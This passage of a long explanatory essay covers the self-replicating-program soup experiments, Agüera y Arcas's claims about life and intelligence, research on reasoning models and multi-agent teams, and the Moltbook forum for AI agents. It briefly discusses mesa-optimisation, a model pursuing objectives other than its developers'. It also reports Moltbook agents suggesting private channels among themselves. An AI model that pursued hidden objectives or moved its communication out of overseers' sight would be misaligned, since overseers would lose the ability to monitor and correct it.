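Copiers are hard to spot directly, since one may copy only part of itself or need several steps, so the team looked for their effect on the whole soup. Their measure, *high-order entropy*, is the soup's entropy per byte minus the number of bits per byte that remain after a text compressor has shortened the soup. The entropy depends only on how often each byte value occurs, while the compressed size also depends on repeated sequences. In a random soup both are about 8 bits per byte, so the score is about 0. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the entropy is 6 and the compressed size is almost 0, which gives a score near 6. A soup of only zeros also scores 0.

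Of 1,000 standard runs, 40 per cent showed the jump in this score within 16,000 epochs. In a run that the team traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared around epoch 2,355. Zeros then spread through the soup and disrupted it, and a different family of copiers took over.

The team concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, rather than because some soups contain a copier from the start. They ran 1,000 random soups for only 128 epochs, long enough for a copier to spread if it was already there, and saw three takeovers. When they planted one hand-written copier in each soup, it took over 22 per cent of the time, because another program often overwrites a lone copier before it can spread. If natural copiers survive about as often, three takeovers suggest that roughly 14 soups in 1,000 began with one, far too few to explain the 40 per cent takeover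 rate. The team also switched mutation off and fixed the order of the pairings in advance, and about half of those runs still produced a takeover.

The result held in some other languages. In a version of Forth, which has a copier only one byte long, copiers took over nearly all soups within 1,000 epochs, and the programs that copied whole strings built on the one-byte copier. Programs for the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, produced successive waves of copiers on a grid. But SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and may then jump, produced none in billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the team could write was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allows a 25-byte copier, but it produced none either, although copiers inserted by hand spread readily in both versions.

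### A control the first experiment lacked

The 2024 paper compared pairing with mutation to pairing without mutation. It did not include mutation without pairing, because the team could detect only takeovers, and programs that never meet cannot take over a soup. By 2026 the team had a direct test for self-copying, which runs a program repeatedly against random partners and counts how many of its 64 bytes survive five generations of copying. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used this test to compare pairing with several kinds of random search. Agüera y Arcas is one of its five authors.

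| Source of the programs | Average number tested before a copier appears |
|---|---|
| Pairing in a soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random bytes | 29 million |
| Fresh bytes in the proportions that paired programs write | 1.7 million |
| Fresh bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can start the two heads at matching places in the two programs. When the team changed only one byte in 200 at each step, the last mix still needed only 1.9 million programs, while evenly random bytes needed 950 million. Pairing does better than random search with an unadjusted mix, but a very modest adjustment, choosing between instructions and filler with equal probability, makes random search ten times as fast as pairing.

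The same paper tested whether copiers have to be built up from smaller pieces. The team defined a merger as any copying of a sequence of two or more bytes that no earlier step had copied together. One merger can contain the products of others, so each has a depth. The team cancelled every interaction that went beyond a set depth or combined pieces from too many sources. Copiers still appeared, though somewhat more slowly under the tightest of these limits. Even when the team forbade all copying, a copier appeared in 40 per cent of runs within 50 million epochs. The limits did stop copiers from taking over the soup, so merger in this sense helps a copier to spread but is not needed for one to arise.

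This weakens one of Agüera y Arcas's stronger claims. The abstract of a talk he gave in June 2025, reproduced in Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), says that artificial life of this kind evolves through symbiogenesis rather than the random mutation and selection that Darwinian theory usually presumes. Knierim and colleagues still believe that living things make powerful use of recombination, but they no longer consider the soup an effective model of it. In an interview with Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, Agüera y Arcas conceded that the soup's complexity is no greater than random selection can produce. "But the key is that you don't need mutation," he added. He is right about mutation, which surprised him at the time, but in the newer experiments copiers didn't need merger either.

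The experiment also had precedents. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza found self-copying programs by random search. In the biologist Thomas Ray's Tierra, parasites and partnerships evolved among the descendants of a hand-written copying program. The Google team's contribution was to start without a copier, vary the programming languages, and show that interaction alone can be enough to produce one.

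### From copying to prediction

In *What is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) makes the soup part of a larger argument that begins with the mathematician John von Neumann. Around 1950, von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build another like itself. It would need a tape of instructions, a part that follows them, and a part that copies the tape for the offspring. In living cells, DNA is the tape, ribosomes build proteins from its instructions, and an enzyme copies the DNA. A device that can follow any such instructions is a general-purpose computer, so Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is computation. He told the Harvard Gazette that he considers brains, too, to be literally computational.

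The soup bears mainly on the claim that computation leads to life, which is the converse of von Neumann's argument that life requires computation. Penguin Random House's summary of *What Is Life?*, a shorter book that forms the first part of the larger one, states that life "evolves spontaneously in environments capable of supporting computation". But no copier appeared in SUBLEQ, which can compute anything that any other language can. Writing in Nautilus, Agüera y Arcas adds the condition of "enough time", which makes the claim consistent with this result but weaker. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 25 bytes, so finding a copier of that length by luck may take far longer than the age of the universe. The languages in which copiers arose also have built-in ways to move data, while a SUBLEQ program has to build copying out of subtraction. Some computing environments favour life far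 more than others, and nobody has a general theory of which ones do. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges in the same article that there is no mathematical proof of the claim.

He next argues that merger makes life more complex because, although random change has no direction, a compound can exist only after its parts. Nobody could tie a stone point to a stick before there were stone points. Each merger also lets more parts compute at once. He reports that later programs in the soup often fill most of their 64 bytes with nested loops and run thousands of operations, though copying needs only a few hundred. He attributes this growth to further mergers. The 2026 experiments covered how copiers first appear and spread, so they leave open what happens afterwards. He is right that parts must come before wholes, but this establishes only the order of events. Mergers could still be rare, and lineages could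 still become simpler, as the parasites that lost their mitochondria did.

In a conversation with Bratton in Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas argues that Margulis, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw only the largest mergers. He thinks smaller ones happen all the time, for example whenever a virus leaves its genes in a host's DNA. Asked whether humans and AI are entering a ninth major transition, he said yes. His criterion was "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale", by which the Industrial Revolution may be a bigger transition than the emergence of termites. McShea and Simpson complained of this habit of calling whatever seems important a "transition". His criterion also differs from one that requires a new individual that reproduces. Agüera y Arcas does not expect AI to replace people, since bacteria survived the arrival of complex cells and found new places to live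 inside them.

The soup is weak evidence against natural selection, although some readers have taken the book as a challenge to it. Programs that copy themselves become common and the others disappear, which is selection in its simplest form. Agüera y Arcas described "a Darwinian selection for purpose right from the beginning" to Crockett (2025), in *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*. *Is AI intelligent?*, a review by Goodall, a cultural historian at Western Sydney University, suggests that selection may no longer be the main explanation of evolution if the soup does reflect how life develops, but that is a large assumption. Goodall finds the ideas important but the book, at over 600 pages, too long and full of digressions.

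The last part of the argument is that anything that lasts in a changing world has to predict it, and that intelligence is the ability to do so. Agüera y Arcas's evidence comes mainly from language models. His team at Google had built software that guesses the next word on a phone keyboard, and neither he nor most of his colleagues thought a larger version would reason. But in 2021 LaMDA, a Google model trained to predict the next word, could explain a joke and write a short working function that was not in its training data. He answers the objection that such models are "just" statistics with the example of multiplication. A program can memorise the one-digit times table, but to predict the products of three-digit numbers with limited storage, it has to find a method for multiplying.

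Other minds are among the hardest things to predict, because they are also predicting you. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, Agüera y Arcas links this mutual prediction to the rapid growth of brains in primates, whales, bats and birds that live in large groups. Cunning and cooperation could both drive that growth, but his "guess" is that cooperation matters more, because it benefits the group as well as the individual. None of this is based on the soup, whose programs overwrite their partners without modelling them. One could accept his claim that intelligence is prediction and reject his claims about merger, or the reverse.

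### The Noema essay and the social brain

Agüera y Arcas and Manyika presented the book's main ideas in their Noema essay months before the book came out. They gave most of these ideas a section each: computing exists in nature, future computers should work more like brains, intelligence is prediction, general intelligence may already be here, and intelligence is collective. The last idea is the closest to the argument of *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, which the two wrote with Bratton in 2026.

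They describe intelligence as a "social fractal", a pattern of cooperation that repeats at every scale. The outer layer of the human brain consists of many similar columns of cells, which start out able to learn almost anything and then specialise, like experts in a community with no one in charge. People also specialise, and together they know far more than any one person. On this view, a language model trained on the writing of millions of people is already superhuman in breadth. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions from nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields. The leading models of the time scored between 3.3 and 18.8 per cent, and the two authors suspect a typical person would score close to zero.

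They also call human society a superorganism because few city dwellers could survive alone in the woods. Nejad Kourki and others dispute this step, since people can depend on one another without their societies reproducing.

For AI, they recommend systems that look more like growing social networks than single, ever-larger models, but their evidence doesn't clearly favour this. They note that large single models develop specialised modules during training, and that some developers build a model as a closely connected group of sub-models. If specialisation can happen inside one model, the social theory of intelligence could be right and the best AI could still be a single system. Preferring many separate agents would require evidence that separation adds something, such as different experience or independent checking.

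The essay expresses hope that a social approach will also "reframe AI safety debates". It treats concern about mesa-optimisation as concern about models that keep learning, and answers that chatbots already learn within a conversation. Safety researchers generally use the term for a trained model that pursues an objective of its own, which may differ from the one its developers intended. A chatbot's ability to pick up a new task is weak evidence about which objectives it has.

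### Large models as libraries and markets

One can accept that intelligence is collective without thinking that AI models are minds. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who had also worked on the soup, argued this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in March 2025. They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what others know. A market price condenses the plans of many buyers and sellers into one number, and a trader can act on it without knowing how anyone makes the goods. A large model condenses text in a similar way, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

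Both sides attribute much of a model's ability to the people whose work it learned from, and both accept that a model loses detail when it compresses that work. They disagree about whether compression produces understanding. Agüera y Arcas thinks that compressing well enough forces it, as with multiplication. Farrell and colleagues hold that models "have no conception of truth and falsity" and only generate probable text. They expect models to be most accurate in situations common in the training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The multiplication example works because a simple rule lies behind the table. Experiments on unfamiliar cases could test whether a model has found such rules elsewhere, and the answer may well differ by subject.

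Farrell and colleagues also argued that people, unlike libraries and markets, act on the world, revise their beliefs when they are wrong, and form new goals. They accepted that an artificial system could in principle do the same, but thought existing systems were very far from it and doubted that larger models would close the gap. On his website, Shalizi (2025) more bluntly called language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

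The argument is stronger for models than for the systems engineers build from them. A coding agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again is acting and revising, though in a narrow world. Its goals still usually come from whoever gave it the job. Agüera y Arcas ties prediction to survival, and language models are an odd case here too, because a bacterium dies if it predicts badly, whereas engineers train a model further or replace it.

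The comparison with markets also raises the question of who gains, which people tend to overlook when they describe the process as a merger. Writers and publishers need each other, yet each profits when the other charges less. Farrell and colleagues expect the same conflict between the people who produce information and the few companies that own large models. Biological partners have such conflicts too, and needing each other is not enough to resolve them.

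Although Farrell and colleagues have doubts about machine minds, their proposal is close to that of Agüera y Arcas and Manyika. They suggest "society-like" ecologies in which models with different perspectives debate one another and produce hybrid views. Part of the aim is to counter a single model's pull towards the average, which could make culture more uniform. Even a large society made up of copies of one model might have the same problem.

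## 2025 to 2026: Experiments on internal debate and on teams of agents

When Agüera y Arcas and Manyika recommended building AI like a growing social network, they had little evidence that separate agents add anything a single model lacks. Experiments since then have tested two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a single model reasons better when it writes as if several speakers were arguing. The second is that several agents do better than one. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second, and may even count against it, since a model that can produce the argument by itself has less need for other agents.

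### Several voices in one model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argued that this working often reads like a conversation, with questions, objections and changes of mind. The paper called this pattern a *society of thought*, echoing Minsky's "society of mind". Its five authors include Agüera y Arcas and Evans.

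The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models not trained for reasoning. The most useful comparisons are between closely related models. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 from the same base, so they differ mainly in their later training. To find the conversations, the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four behaviours in each transcript: asking a question and then answering it, moving to a different approach, objecting to something earlier, and reconciling two views. Gemini's counts matched a human rater's moderately well for questions (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement) and better for objections (0.86).

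On the same problems, and after adjusting for the length of their reasoning, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change approach. The gaps between QwQ-32B and the ordinary model related to it were 46 and 38 points. R1 also did more of this on harder problems. On one chemistry question, R1's reasoning included an objection that the compound was not benzene, while V3's continued without objection to a wrong answer, which it described as "a reasonable estimate".

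The team also asked Gemini to divide each transcript among speakers and describe their personalities. When R1 tried to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, Gemini found seven voices in the transcript, including a checker who objected that one draft added an idea missing from the original. To test this method, the team removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. Gemini can therefore tell real people apart fairly well, but a model's working has no real people in it, so nobody can check whether seven was the right number. A person revising a sentence alone also produces objections and changes of approach. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no side on whether the text is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind imagining such a discussion.

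These results show how reasoning models write, but not that writing this way improves their answers. The causal evidence comes from two further experiments, in which the team changed a model's internal activity and then its training, as the forum post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* explains.

### Changing the conversation

For the first of these experiments, the team examined a smaller model derived from R1 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, or features, many of which a person can interpret. Out of 32,768 features, they picked one that responds to words such as "Oh!" when they express surprise or realisation. They then strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, one can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

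Strengthening the feature raised the model's accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. With the stronger feature, the model's reasoning also contained more self-questioning, more disagreement with itself and more checks of its results.

The team intervened directly on the feature, so the feature did cause the improvement. It is less clear whether conversation caused it. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening non-conversational ones. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something particular to the surprise feature. It may help because someone who writes "Oh!" or "Wait" usually goes on to check something, even when working alone.

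*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature that appears to represent reasoning may only respond to a cue word such as "wait". Strengthening the feature may then just make the model write that word more often, which leads it to reconsider its answers more. However, Kim, Lai and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of their feature's effect on accuracy came from checking, backtracking and similar habits. This is some evidence against the cue-word explanation, although errors in counting those habits would make the estimate too low.

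The training experiment provides stronger evidence. The team first rewarded Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model not trained to follow instructions, for correct answers to Countdown puzzles and, to a lesser extent, for using the right format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58 per cent. The team did not reward conversation, yet the model came to question and contradict itself more often. It also changed approach more often until about step 160 and then less often, while its attempts to reconcile different views hardly increased. These results are suggestive, but many other things about a model change during training.

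The team then prepared some copies of the model by training them on dialogues between invented characters, and others on monologues that solved the same problems and reached the same correct answers. Both groups went on to the same reward training:

| Model | Training step | After dialogues | After monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

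Models that had practised on arithmetic dialogues also learned faster than unprepared ones to recognise false political headlines, a task the dialogues never mentioned.

So dialogues were better practice than monologues, and this is the best causal evidence in the paper. But the two kinds of text could differ in more than the number of speakers. Characters in a dialogue make false starts and correct each other, while a monologue that goes directly to the right answer contains no mistakes to learn from. Researchers could separate the effect of corrections from the effect of multiple speakers by writing monologues in which one voice makes and corrects the same mistakes. Also, a Qwen model with no preparation eventually caught up with the one that had practised on dialogues, so for that model, at least, the dialogues sped up learning without raising the final score.

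In Science, Evans and colleagues described these results more boldly than the original paper did. They wrote that conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage on hard reasoning tasks", while the original paper says that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal", meaning it may be more than a by-product. The models with that advantage were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but the team had only a statistical analysis of their transcripts. It intervened on far smaller models, which it tested mostly on an arithmetic puzzle.

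*Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning* (2026) is sympathetic to the conversational view but also sets out the main rival explanation, that writing more text gives a model more computation, which may help whatever form the text takes. Kim, Lai and colleagues addressed the simplest version of this objection by adjusting for text length. A harder version comes from experiments in which models do their intermediate reasoning in internal numbers rather than words and can keep several possible solutions open at once. If such models reason equally well, conversation is only one of several ways to explore alternatives.

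### When voting helps

In the simplest team of agents, the members answer separately and then vote, without discussion. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3). The majority is right in both cases, so the vote is correct 78.4 per cent of the time. Five such agents would reach 83.7 per cent, and a very large team would hardly ever be wrong.

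If the three agents always make the same mistakes, the vote's accuracy stays at 70 per cent no matter how many more like them join.

Copies of one model fall somewhere between these cases. Developers usually let a model choose its words with some randomness, so two copies can take different routes to an answer. But the copies learned from the same data and share its gaps. Suppose every copy gets the same fifth of the questions wrong. To be right 70 per cent of the time overall, each copy must be right on 87.5 per cent of the other questions. If mistakes on those are independent, a vote among three copies is right 76.6 per cent of the time overall, and adding more copies cannot raise that above 80 per cent. A vote can also lower accuracy: on questions that each agent gets right only 40 per cent of the time, a vote among three independent agents is right 35.2 per cent of the time.

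An audit of team experiments by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, includes figures for real models from tests by Choi and colleagues in 2025. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, a single run was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote over five runs was right 74.7 per cent of the time. Five fully independent voters, each right 67 per cent of the time, would reach about 79.5 per cent. The comparison is rough because it applies one average to 14 different pairings, but one would expect a shortfall if copies of a model get the same questions wrong.

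### How alike the mistakes are

An operator could try to make models' mistakes independent by using models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how well this is likely to work. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

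This matters for voting whenever there are more than two options. If two of five agents are right, the right answer wins when the other three each choose a different wrong answer, but loses when all three choose the same one.

On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On the first, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent at random. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because examiners write wrong answers to be tempting and people fall for the same ones. But models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, also made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An operator who picks the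 best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Models are also worse at checking each other's work when they make the same mistakes. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marker scored weaker models too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. With 20 firms ranking at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real CVs, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job by any standard, but an applicant whom one model misjudges is also more likely to be misjudged by the next.

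### Debate at equal cost

Agents can also read each other's answers and change their own, which researchers call debate. (In many of these experiments, an "agent" is only a running copy of a model with its own instructions.) Many studies have compared a debate with a single answer from a single model. This comparison favours the debate, because it uses far more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many separate answers one debate costs, if each agent reads only the messages from the previous round:

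number of answers = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and r is the share of a call's text that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and an r of one half, the debate uses as much compute as 20 separate answers. It should therefore be compared with a vote among 20 answers from a single model.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had already criticised research on debate for its inconsistent baselines, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that the choice of baseline changes many results. In nine published studies, he found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single run. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared once the single model could also produce several answers. The baseline also clearly matters in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Debate raised accuracy from 67.0 to 71.5 per cent, but the same five agents would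 have scored 74.7 per cent by voting on their first answers, before reading each other's.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how discussion can make a group worse. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability 0.3, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability 0.2. If 70 per cent of the agents start out right, the first round adds 9 percentage points (0.3 × 0.3) and removes 14 (0.7 × 0.2), which leaves 65 per cent right. With more rounds, the share falls towards 60 per cent. A group that started at 50 per cent would rise towards the same level. The model assumes that these probabilities don't depend on how many other agents are right, which is surely too simple, but it explains why the same debate could help a weak group and harm a strong one.

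Experiments have shown some of this. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of a small reasoning model answered questions over three rounds, either after reading the other nine copies' work or after reviewing only their own. In one test, at least one copy initially had the right answer on 75 per cent of the questions. Debate lowered this to 73 per cent, while solitary review left it unchanged. In another test, debate lowered it from 93 to 91 per cent and solitary review raised it to 94. The differences and samples are small, but once the last agent with the right answer abandons it, a later vote cannot recover it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,211 failed team runs in medicine, coding, finance and other fields. The runs failed more often because the group did not correct a mistake or settled on an answer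 badly than because a single agent's first answer was wrong. Many failures appeared just after the agents first saw each other's work.

Tran and Kiela (2026) ran a stricter comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The questions required several linked facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the founder of its university. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the best kind of team, a debate, 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the gap narrowed to 42.6 against 42.3 per cent. The teams did better with 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to reason much. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. On the harder set of questions, with 5,000 tokens, debates between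 its agents scored 47.0 per cent and a single agent 41.9 per cent, but the margins of error overlapped.

Tran and Kiela explain the general result with a theorem, the data processing inequality. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material its sender wrote it from. An agent with all the material can therefore do at least as well, in principle, as one that reads only a colleague's summary. This assumes that the lone agent uses its material perfectly, which real models don't, so the researchers tested what happened when they corrupted the material. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70 per cent, a team that passed the work along in steps did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences instead did not put the team ahead.

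If all agents read only the same question, discussion can add computation but no new information. The theorem therefore suggests that discussion should help when agents hold different pieces of evidence, which they can combine. Suppose three agents each see one coin and must say whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of them can only guess, but all three together can know. Real models may fail to use this advantage. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a decision among agents, their debate did better than a pool of separate answers, which took less computation, but worse than random guessing among the four options.

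*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that copies of GPT-4.1 that refined ideas in turn scored 45 per cent higher on creativity than copies that did not discuss their work. The reasoning model o3 scored well with or without such structure. This is consistent with the society-of-thought idea that a reasoning model already carries out the discussion internally, but also with the simpler explanation that a better model has less room to improve.

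### Which jobs suit a team

Most of the work so far concerns questions that a model can answer by thinking. Agents in the fuller sense search the web, edit files and react to what happens, and dividing that kind of work could pay off in other ways. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this on the largest scale so far described here. The team, mostly from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT, compared five arrangements:

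- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose results a program simply joins together;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator hands out work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with each other;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

They ran each arrangement with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, which made 260 combinations. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout. Teams and single agents had matching limits on total steps, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for the best and worst teams. On financial analysis, for example, +81% means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

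| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
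| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Averaged over everything, teams scored 0.3 per cent below single agents, an average that hides almost all of interest.

The financial task divides well. One agent can read news and regulation, another company filings, and a third can look at operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in order tended to cover too little. In the Minecraft task, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. To build a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third was necessary, and the agents' messages used up steps that the team needed for the work.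 These results fit Bostrom's remark that collective intelligence does best on problems that split into parallel parts.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report a ceiling. Where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, extra agents tended to lower the score. The evidence for this is mixed. The rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work, but decentralised teams improved slightly on office tasks, where single agents succeeded well over 45 per cent of the time. The ceiling term in the researchers' equation was also no longer reliable when they accounted for the similarity of results within each set of tasks. Success by a single agent still predicted success in general, which is less surprising. If there is a ceiling, better models will push more of today's tasks above it, though people will presumably also give those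 models harder tasks.

Other limitations also call for caution about the exact figures. For software repair and command-line work, each combination attempted only 20 tasks, so a single result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The strongest models tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. The independent teams didn't vote, so their poor results don't contradict the voting arithmetic.

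Mixing different models in a team helped little. Among the 13 mixed teams tested on the web research task, the centralised ones scored 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model. The decentralised ones gained 2 points, most of which the researchers attribute to the stronger member. The added model was usually worse, and the variety did not make up for it.

### How errors spread

Kim, Gu and colleagues write that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures create, as seen in the record of a run, rather than the increase in wrong answers. On average, single agents failed at 53.4 per cent of tasks and independent teams at 63.0 per cent, about 1.2 times as often.

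The more useful finding is that teams catch some errors but introduce others. Single agents lost track of something they had established earlier in 16 to 25 per cent of runs. An orchestrator that read every agent's results cut this to 8.3 per cent. But teams also misread messages and duplicated or dropped tasks, which a single agent cannot do. These coordination failures affected 1.8 per cent of centralised runs and 12.4 per cent of hybrid runs, which had the most complicated rules.

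In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published a study of why such teams fail. They examined seven widely used frameworks for building teams of agents and found that the teams often did little better than a single agent, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). Their collection grew to more than 1,600 annotated runs, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports. They identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. The first group, faults in how people set up the team, made up about 42 per cent of failures in one count. In the online shop described earlier, an example would be a planner that doesn't specify when the testing agent should stop. The second group, misalignment between agents, made up about 37 per cent. This would include a case where the coding agent's work relies on the warehouse updating its records at once, and the testing agent has information about a delay but doesn't share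 it. The rest involved checking the result or ending too soon, as when the tests pass because they test the wrong thing. Better instructions alone did not fix these faults, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that the teams needed deeper structural changes.

Coordination also takes more work as a team grows. In the tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, a single agent took about 7 turns on average and a hybrid team 44. The curve they fitted to their results predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each member too little for its own reasoning. These numbers vary with conditions, however. In their tests of team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a study of agents building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in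 teams of about eight. Total token use still rose as teams grew, and using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean building a better application.

Kim, Gu and colleagues tested teams of no more than nine members. They leave open whether much larger groups would divide into specialists and hierarchies on their own, or whether communication overhead would overwhelm them first.

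## January to September 2026: How large groups of agents behaved

During 2026, groups of agents far larger than these test teams formed, mostly without anyone planning them. These cases can't show whether many agents do better than one, because no one gave a single agent the same work and computing budget for comparison. They are better evidence on whether agents organise themselves without assigned roles, and on how one agent's behaviour spreads to others.

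### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, in late January 2026. Its slogan is "Humans welcome to observe". The forum works much like Reddit. Agents start communities called submolts, write posts, and comment and vote on each other's posts. They do this through an interface for programs, so they don't need a web browser.

OpenClaw was the most common scaffold among the agents that Lewis (2026) studied there in *Autoreflection*. It is a free personal assistant that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. He renamed it twice after trademark trouble with Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports trying the software and calls it unsafe for anyone without serious technical expertise.

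An OpenClaw agent is largely a set of text files. One wakes the agent on a schedule, another describes its character, and another holds a summary of its history, often written by the agent itself. Each time the agent wakes, the software feeds these files to a language model, which does some work and may edit the files before it stops. Only the files and anything the agent has stored elsewhere carry over to the next session.

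Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas wrote Antikythera's *The Silicon Interior* when the site was little more than a week old and had, by their count, 1.5 million agents. They took it as an early sign that any singularity would come from many interacting minds, some of them human. Agents had founded a parody religion called Crustafarianism, issued joke cryptocurrencies, debated their rights and suggested setting up private channels. The three writers sent their own OpenClaw agent to study the forum, and it collected terms that agents used there, including "session-death" for the end of a chat and "prompt-thrownness" for the experience of arriving in the world as a string of text.

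The three writers called the way agents shared skills and files "synthetic symbiogenesis" and compared it to bacteria swapping genes. But bacteria that swap genes remain separate organisms, and an agent that copies a skill file from another doesn't merge with it or give up any independence. The sharing on Moltbook was more like people in a trade picking up a useful technique from each other.

They also suggested that agents quickly develop norms against behaviour such as spamming, and that AI safety could build on this. Yet by their own account the forum had turned into a "spam-choked moonscape" in little more than a week, so any norms the agents had against spam did not prevent it.

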